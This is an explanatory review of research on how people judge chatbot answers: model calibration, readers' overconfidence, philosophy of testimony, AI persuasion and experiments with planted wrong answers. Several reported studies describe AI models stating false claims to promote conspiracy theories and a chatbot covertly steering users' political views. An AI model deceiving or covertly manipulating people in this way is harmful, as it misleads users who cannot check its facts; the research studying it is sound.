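Real readers of chatbot answers have some of Ben's overconfidence and most of Ana's trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal probabilities three models assigned to their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first round, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each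 answer was right without seeing the model's internal probability.

The researchers call the difference in calibration between model and reader the *calibration gap*, and the difference in discrimination the *discrimination gap*. The last column of the table comes from a second round with 179 other people, in which the explanations varied in how sure they sounded.

| | Model's internal probability | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers when wording matched the internal probability |
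|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 10 points | 26 points | 15 points |
| GPT-3.5: discrimination | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 15 points | 29 points | 23 points |
| PaLM 2: discrimination | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Small GPT-4o: calibration error | 14 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Small GPT-4o: discrimination | 78% | 59% | 69% |

The discrimination gap is the more consistent of the two. For all three models, readers rated the right answer above the wrong one only about 60% of the time, while the model's own probabilities did so at least 75% of the time. Most of the information in those probabilities didn't reach readers. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not detectably better than the rest at telling right answers from wrong ones.

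The calibration gap was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o. Readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much, but the choice of questions may have contributed to this, because the experiment covered the whole range of internal probabilities and so included many hard questions. The small GPT-4o got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so even a reader who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about equally well on the full exam and on the selected questions.

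In the second round, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. As one would hope, people were less confident in an answer when its wording expressed less confidence. But they were also more confident in answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in those with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident in a bare answer with a statement of confidence. The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with them and 57% with the bare answer, a difference too small to count as real.

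To test the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved (see table). The researchers chose these cut-offs to get the best result from the same data, which somewhat inflates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5's readers was 65% and calibration error was 20 points, still better than with ordinary explanations. Because the matching cases were selected from a mixed set, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording was reliable throughout.

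Honest wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. People in the multiple-choice groups estimated whether the model was right, then answered the question themselves. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Outside the laboratory, people can look up an answer they doubt, so the experiment probably understates how useful it is to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

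Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model's explanations sound surer than its internal probability warrants. Training may reward the long, assured answers that people prefer, or, once a model has written down an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) has evidence that fits the second guess. It compares models' confidence in answers to exam questions when the answer appears as the model's own and when it appears in the user's message. Models were more confident and less well calibrated when the answer appeared as their own.

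### Do newer models express confidence better?

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. The questions ranged from arithmetic to things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though a single person is a weak basis for comparison.

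Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The paper treats this as a sign of bad calibration, but the score also depends on discrimination. Ana, for example, is perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does point to miscalibration. The model was one of the newest in the test, and it did worse than Google's previous generation.

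Average figures can also hide errors in both directions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 somewhat older models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one task, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated how likely the guess was to be close. They put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when the true figure was under 10%. Across the whole task, the confidence of models that reason step by step matched their accuracy, at 54%, while the other models were 67% confident and 53% accurate.

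On medical questions, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated, if anything slightly underconfident, while the other models it covers were overconfident. Adding cues of uncertainty to the questions didn't meaningfully lower any model's confidence.

These tests rely on asking a model to give its confidence as a number, but a person who asks an ordinary question usually gets prose without one. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* are newer than any of the models in these tests, and most of their wrong answers expressed no doubt. A model can therefore state its confidence fairly accurately when asked for a number, while its everyday answers still don't show the reader how confident it is.

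### What happens to hedges when AIs pass text along

A text may express the right amount of doubt and still reach readers with the wrong amount, because people increasingly read AI summaries, some of them made from other AI summaries. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Lost Before Translation* with a version of the telephone game. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a text and told it to pass on the important parts to the next AI. They repeated this 100 times, with a fresh copy of the model at each step, then had it write a version for a human reader.

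Ten of the starting texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners and weight, but their language ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps they were all near 4.4, although the evidence about sweeteners had not changed.

About 200 people then read a hedged text and an assertive one, either in their original versions or after the 100 steps, and rated them from 1 to 7.

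| | Hedged: original | Hedged: after AI | Assertive: original | Assertive: after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Confidence seems appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Readers found the hedged text more credible after some of its hedges were removed, but they also found the assertive text more credible after it was toned down. They seem to have liked a moderate, polished tone, since confidence alone wouldn't explain both gains. Part of the gain may also be due to the originals, which the researchers had written to sound unusually hesitant or unusually certain. Readers were no more inclined to use sweeteners despite finding the texts more credible, and for the hedged text their interest fell slightly, though this could be chance. But they were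 more willing to share both revised texts, which matters if the people they share them with never see the originals.

A hundred steps is far more than most texts go through, but much of the loss came early. In another part of the study, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along a news article about library renovations and tracked 26 details. Hedges, such as a budget being "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, while the name of the city always remained. The article contained only two hedges, so this is weak evidence about hedges in general. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and they rated it as less informative. But a reader who sees only the shortened version can't tell whether a detail or a warning was removed.

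## Whether people are credulous

Readers often overestimate a chatbot's confidence and accuracy. Counting these mistakes doesn't establish whether people are credulous, because credulity depends on how good their reasons are for believing an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

### What counts as credulity

Credulity is a tendency to believe more readily than the evidence warrants. Suppose four people miss a Sunday train because a chatbot gave them the weekday timetable. Carla had asked it for Sunday train times all year, and it had always been right. Dev saw a different time on the station's notice board but went with the chatbot. Erin suspected that the answer was wrong but didn't bother to check. Finn had never asked a chatbot about trains, and believed it because the answer was detailed and confidently worded.

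Finn is the clearest case of credulity. Carla had good evidence but was unlucky. Dev showed *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. Erin doubted the answer about as much as she should have, but she was lazy and acted as if she didn't. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, defines gullibility more narrowly, as accepting harmful messages because of too much deference. If the wrong timetable had done Finn no harm, he wouldn't count as gullible by that definition, but he would still have believed too readily.

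A patient usually can't judge a doctor's diagnosis, but can roughly judge the doctor from their licence, their record and the fact that a hospital investigates serious mistakes. Whether or not the diagnosis is right, a patient who believes the doctor for these reasons isn't credulous, but one who would have believed anyone in a white coat is. Kubsch (2026) makes much the same distinction in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, by asking how well readers use the evidence they have.

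Someone who believes a usually accurate chatbot is harder to classify. If it has been right 95% of the time on questions the user could check, being 95% sure of its next answer seems reasonable. But a model is much more likely to guess wrong if the next question is about the birthday of a little-known scientist. A user who knows this and is still 95% sure is credulous. One who doesn't know it is relying on an average that doesn't apply, though that average may be the best evidence they have.

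Trusting people aren't necessarily credulous either. Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, in which the people most inclined to think others can be trusted were also the best at working out whom to trust. Harkness suggests that we learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting people and sometimes finding out from bad experience that we were wrong. Chatbot users can learn this way only if they find out which answers were wrong.

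### Whether trust has to be earned

Philosophers call what people tell each other *testimony*, and they have long disagreed about when we may believe it. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust witnesses only because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) explains that Reid thought God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. He called the second the "Principle of Credulity" and thought people were entitled to follow it.

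Hume's account is hard for ordinary people to satisfy. Few have checked enough testimony to know how reliable it is, and much of what they would check it against also came from testimony. Reid also argued that if people learned to trust from experience, trust would grow with age, but children trust the most. Reid's own account seems to excuse gullibility, though in the philosopher Tyler Burge's modern version, we may accept what someone presents as true unless we have stronger reasons not to.

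Neither Hume nor Reid had to consider a speaker with no reputation to lose and perhaps no intentions. Hume's account covers such a speaker fairly easily, because it treats testimony like the readings of a thermometer, which we trust for their past accuracy. But the relevant record is hard to find. A chatbot's accuracy on capital cities is a poor guide to its accuracy on birthdays, and developers keep replacing their models with new ones that have no record yet.

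Reid's account applies less well to AI. He held that we can safely believe speakers by default because they tend to tell the truth. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites philosophers who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as people do. If they are right, a chatbot has no disposition to be truthful in Reid's sense. Marchal and colleagues reply that an AI system doesn't need intentions or an understanding of truth to produce justified outputs, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. This may justify trusting a reliable system, but not trusting every system by default, because someone still has to find out which ones are reliable, as Hume required.

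The two accounts lead to similar advice about obscure facts, because anyone who knows that models sometimes invent such details has the kind of reason for doubt that Burge's exception allows.

### Whether understanding begins with believing

Hume and Reid were mainly asking what people are entitled to believe, while the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked how people actually form beliefs. They argued in the early 1990s that understanding a statement begins with accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. On this view, a distracted person may go on believing something they would otherwise have rejected.

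To test this, they told people to learn words of the Hopi language from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence, the word TRUE or FALSE appeared, and the researchers sometimes distracted people while they were taking it in. As the theory predicted, distraction led people to remember false sentences as true.

Sperber and colleagues doubt that this shows automatic belief. The participants had little reason to remember that a Monishna is not a star, because it made no difference to them. When later asked whether the sentence was true, they may have guessed that it was, because someone had asserted it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov tested this objection in 2005 with an otherwise similar experiment that used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

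In other experiments that Kubsch cites, people slowed down when they read claims that contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. This suggests that some checking starts during reading. Gilbert may still be right about statements that readers don't care about, but people usually care about the answer to a question they have asked a chatbot. They also don't see the word FALSE after a wrong answer, so even if belief did come first, we could learn little from the experiment about how often people notice errors that nobody has pointed out.

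### The case for vigilance

Sperber and colleagues, who include Mercier, think that everyone has epistemic vigilance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers can sometimes gain by deceiving their listeners.
2. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, and communication would break down.
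3. Communication has not broken down.
4. So listeners must filter what they hear well enough for listening to be worthwhile on average.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that much of speakers' honesty is an effect of listeners' vigilance. Speakers gain less from lying when listeners are likely to catch it. He is replying to the objection that communication might also survive because most speakers are honest for other reasons.

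People filter what they are told by judging whether the speaker knows the subject and means well, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues cite evidence that this begins early in life. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false, three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false. But even trained adults are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, so vigilance probably depends more on knowing the speaker's record and motives than on observing their manner.

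By 2020, Mercier had gone further, arguing that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. He points out that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail, and that people more often reject valuable messages, such as advice to get vaccinated, than accept false ones.

The argument supports only the claim that vigilance works well enough on average, in conditions like those it evolved in. People who are good at judging what to believe from neighbours whose records and motives they know may be bad at judging a stranger who writes well about everything.

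### Whether accountability makes the difference

Kubsch, who studies science education at Umeå University, accepts Mercier's case for human speakers but argues that it doesn't extend to AI. People use fluency and confidence to decide whom to trust. These cues are informative among people because a confident speaker who keeps being wrong loses their reputation. Developers train models to produce answers that readers prefer, which makes the answers fluent and confident, but nobody's reputation depends on any particular answer. Kubsch concludes that people's ability to judge whom to trust is intact, but the cues it relies on are no longer reliable. This resembles the earlier point about costly signals, except that it concerns the loss of accountability rather than the effort of writing.

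AI companies do have reputations, though, and customers who can leave. If Sperber is right that listeners' vigilance keeps speakers honest, users' vigilance should put some pressure on developers. But users can only complain about errors they notice, so a developer who relied only on users' ratings would tend to fix those errors and leave the rest. Kubsch's argument is strongest for the errors that remain, which are also the ones readers most need help with.

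A second objection is that readers can still judge the content. Kubsch agrees and gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that every bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject this. If the AI instead cites the "work-energy theorem" and wrongly blames gravity, the student may sense that something doesn't fit but dismiss the doubt because the terms sound impressive. The answer still conflicts with what the student knows, so Kubsch thinks that people also need the habit of acting on such doubts. But someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may not know anything that conflicts with a wrong answer.

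According to Kubsch's theoretical paper, researchers have yet to measure this habit, especially when the AI is confidently wrong. But if readers can't judge the source and often can't judge the content, an AI should be able to mislead them about as easily as it informs them, and there is good evidence on this point.

### When an AI argues for a false belief

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued either for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. The table shows three experiments with versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

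| Version of the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in the theories by about as much as it lowered it. With the safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). If people were good at spotting invented evidence, arguing for the theories should have worked less well than arguing against them. The results therefore count against a strong version of Mercier's view, at least for claims that people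 were already unsure about.

These results don't show that the participants were credulous, however. With the safeguards removed, the AI raised average belief from about 54 to 68. If these ratings are treated as probabilities, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8. A source known only to be right three times out of four on such questions should triple the odds. The average participant thus gave the AI less weight than a moderately reliable source would deserve. Some participants' beliefs changed far more, though. In the second experiment, one person's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour went from 49 to 99.

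In the first experiment, people also changed their minds again when an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But Costello and colleagues had told the participants that the first AI had misled them, and people rarely get such a clear correction outside a study. Some newer models are also less likely to mislead people in this way. GPT-5.2, for example, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

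People seem to have been persuaded by the apparent evidence. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but not significantly less effective at debunking them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports debunking experiments in which shortening the AI's answers, or openly stating that it was trying to persuade, made no great difference. Only telling the AI to argue without facts and evidence made it much less persuasive.

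*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also links AI's persuasiveness to the information it supplies. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it.

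All this fits Mercier's view that people respond to reasons, but it also shows that people who can judge whether a fact would support a conclusion often can't tell whether the fact is real. Kubsch's reply to Mercier therefore works better for invented details than for polished style. A chatbot, unlike a person, doesn't risk embarrassment when someone looks for a document it made up.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, someone who changed their mind because an AI gave them good reasons was neither manipulated nor credulous. But a reader who can't check the facts may not be able to tell persuasion from manipulation.

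### Whether people trust machines more than people

People sometimes favour machines over other people and sometimes do the reverse. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found *algorithm aversion*, in which people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. The results probably differ partly because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail. Such aversion is the opposite of credulity, because people trust the machine less than its record warrants.

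People may also trust AI because they distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each situation, the students chose an adult, a peer, a priest, a voice assistant or an AI chatbot as their guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI chatbots 28%, mostly preferring AI for facts and people for social and moral questions. Students who trusted people less chose AI more often.

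This is weak evidence that distrust causes reliance on AI. The sample was small, and the students had to choose one of the options, so those who distrusted priests and peers had fewer to choose from. It also isn't credulous to ask an AI when the light bulb was invented.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that isolate the effect of believing that one is talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought their partner was a person and others thought it was an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its position was fixed. Participants may therefore have been persuaded partly because they saw no point in arguing,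 which is different from thinking the AI must be right.

### What happens when people catch the AI out

Vigilant people should trust a source less after it has misled them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a ten-question quiz in which people earned money for right answers. For each question, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chatted with the quiz taker and argued for one of two answers. That answer was picked at random, so it could be right or wrong. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

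Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. But when it argued for wrong answers, the share of people who chose them fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or some 14 points over the quiz. When it argued for right answers, there was no clear decline. Human persuaders lost no influence in either case. In a follow-up experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3 was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, and its influence in that case also declined over the quiz.

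The quiz takers seem to have become warier of the AI after catching it in an error. When Claude had argued for a wrong answer and a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right one, that quiz taker went along with its later arguments 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. People who know more are more likely to catch an error and also need less advice, which could explain part of this gap. But there was almost no gap with human persuaders, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the quiz takers grew tired of the AI's style, since both models repeated the same rhetorical patterns much more than people did.

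Liu and colleagues found some support for Kubsch's worry about confident language. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for a small part of its advantage. But the analysis only counted words, and the counts may reflect other features of the text.

The quiz also gave people far more chances to learn than ordinary use does. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a typical quiz taker saw five wrong answers in ten questions. Someone using a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would have to ask 100 questions, on average, to get five wrong answers, and may not notice any of them. A more accurate chatbot misleads people less often, but it also gives them fewer chances to learn when to doubt it.

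### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Most of these experiments put people in conversations designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

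For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, over eight weeks. It argued only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

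| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The more sensitive attitude scale did show a small effect, but only just.

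The effect is small in large part because many people never saw the argument, so it is weaker support for Mercier's view than it might seem. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it, and their attitudes can't be used to judge how vigilant people are.

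Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument shifted people who did receive it by 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Those who talked more about related subjects, and so encountered the argument more than twice as often, moved no further than the rest. This looks more like resistance, but a passing remark gives people fewer reasons to change their minds than a full conversation does. The timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, while some had heard the quiet arguments weeks earlier.

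People who had used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but they suggest that a company would risk losing some users if it pushed them harder.

In the open conversation, people were far more likely to say that the AI was biased and trying to persuade them, but it still moved them by 21 points. We don't know from the experiment whether the AI's arguments were accurate, so we can't tell whether people were right to change their minds.

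Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in experiments hasn't translated into real-world influence. Results from Velez and colleagues suggest one reason is that people seldom have the conversations in which AI is persuasive. They cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

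This offers less protection against ordinary factual errors. A company that wants to change people's views on basic income has to wait for the subject to come up, but someone who asks a chatbot when a train leaves has already raised the subject, wants an answer, and probably has no earlier opinion to defend.

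## What people do when the AI is wrong

In ordinary use, nobody records which of a chatbot's answers were wrong and what people did with them, so researchers have to plant wrong answers. Two teams did this on a large scale in 2026. One used puzzles that people could check with a little thought, and the other used film trivia that most people couldn't check from memory. The difference matters because accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance only if the person could reasonably have caught the error.

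### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The Cognitive Reflection Test is made up of puzzles like this, and psychologists use it to see whether people question their first thought.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven such puzzles to a total of 1,372 participants across three experiments. For most participants, the survey included a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation.

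In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it had right and 31.5% of those it had wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

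People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and so raised their average accuracy to about 51%, some 5 points higher than that of people working alone. But their confidence was 11.7 points higher, about twice the difference in accuracy. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not detectably less confident.

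### When following the AI pays

Whether people were wise to follow the chatbot depends on how often it was right. The paper doesn't work this out, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, and people's accuracy with right and with wrong advice stays as it was in Study 1. Their average accuracy, in per cent, is then

71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p)

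The average score with the chatbot is higher than 45.8%, the score without AI, once the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. So access to the chatbot helped on average, even though the researchers had made it wrong half the time. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 50%, which also beats working alone. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the average would be 69%, and wrong advice would lower it by less than one point. These estimates assume fixed accuracies, but people might well consult a better chatbot more often.

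People gained although they were poor at telling good advice from bad. A common measure of this ability is d′ ("d prime"), which converts the two rates of following into positions on a bell curve and takes the difference. It is 0 for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. In Study 1 it comes to

d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.798) ≈ 1.45 − 0.83 ≈ 0.6

where z turns a share into a position on the curve. Under the usual assumptions, that corresponds to ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for Steyvers and colleagues' readers.

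### Surrender or offloading

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the head, and describe two ways of using it. In *cognitive offloading*, people hand over a defined task but keep thinking about the result, as with a calculator. In *cognitive surrender*, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave point out that surrender isn't always irrational, because some systems judge better than people.

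When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, which the researchers counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

This method can't show whether anyone stopped thinking. Suppose Gita decides the ball costs 10 cents and asks the chatbot to make sure, and it gives the same answer. Hugo works out that the ball costs 5 cents but changes his mind after reading the chatbot's explanation. Iris copies the chatbot's answer without reading the puzzle. All three count as surrendering, though only Iris clearly fits the definition. Jonas, who remembers the puzzle from school and ignores the chatbot's answer, counts as offloading even though he left none of the thinking to the chatbot.

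The Study 1 figures also suggest that many people were like Gita. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the advice made no difference on the other puzzles, people gave about 14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 fewer right answers for every 100 times they consulted the chatbot. They followed the wrong advice about 80 times out of 100, so in roughly 53 of those 80 cases they would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often presumably with the same tempting answer. Some of them may still have copied the answer without thinking, but the advice changed the outcome in only about a third of the cases that count as surrender.

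To tell Gita from Iris, an experiment would have to ask people for their own answers before showing them the chatbot's, or record how they spent their time.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people with good advice still did better than unhurried people without any. But across all three studies, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both for people without AI and for people with good advice, so the advice raised scores without making people less sensitive to the limit. Shaw and Nave conclude instead that good advice cushions people against time pressure.

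In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The last two rows of the table use the same calculation as for Study 1.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
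| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| AI helps on average if right more often than | 31% | 53% |

With money and feedback, people rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed right advice slightly more. They therefore became better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, not simply more suspicious of it, partly no doubt because they solved more of the puzzles themselves. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The feedback also let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes, which nobody in the other group learned for certain.

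Still, when the chatbot was wrong, these motivated people scored almost 19 points lower than they did without AI. They also had more to lose by deferring to it, so it now had to be right more than about 53% of the time to be worth having. That figure is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard were less affected by it. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

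### Saying "I don't know"

*Suspending judgement* means declining to answer or believe because one doesn't know enough. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always answer incorrectly.

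In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to reply about 10% of the time. The later studies used three answers per question that the model had written in advance. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it.

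| Study | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, people with AI almost stopped answering "I don't know", including in the one where nobody had asked for advice. That study's result matters because search engines now show AI summaries by default. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people with AI were 76% confident on average and people without it were 30% confident, although the people without AI were right almost three times as often.

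In Study 4, with no money at stake, the AI added 53 wrong answers for every 100 questions. It reduced "I don't know" by 33 and right answers by 20, so more than a third of the extra wrong answers replaced right ones. Two of the 18 prepared answers, one about a green turtle and one about white football shirts, were at least partly right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the answer about the shirts. People with AI and no money at stake scored about the same, between 7% and 11%.

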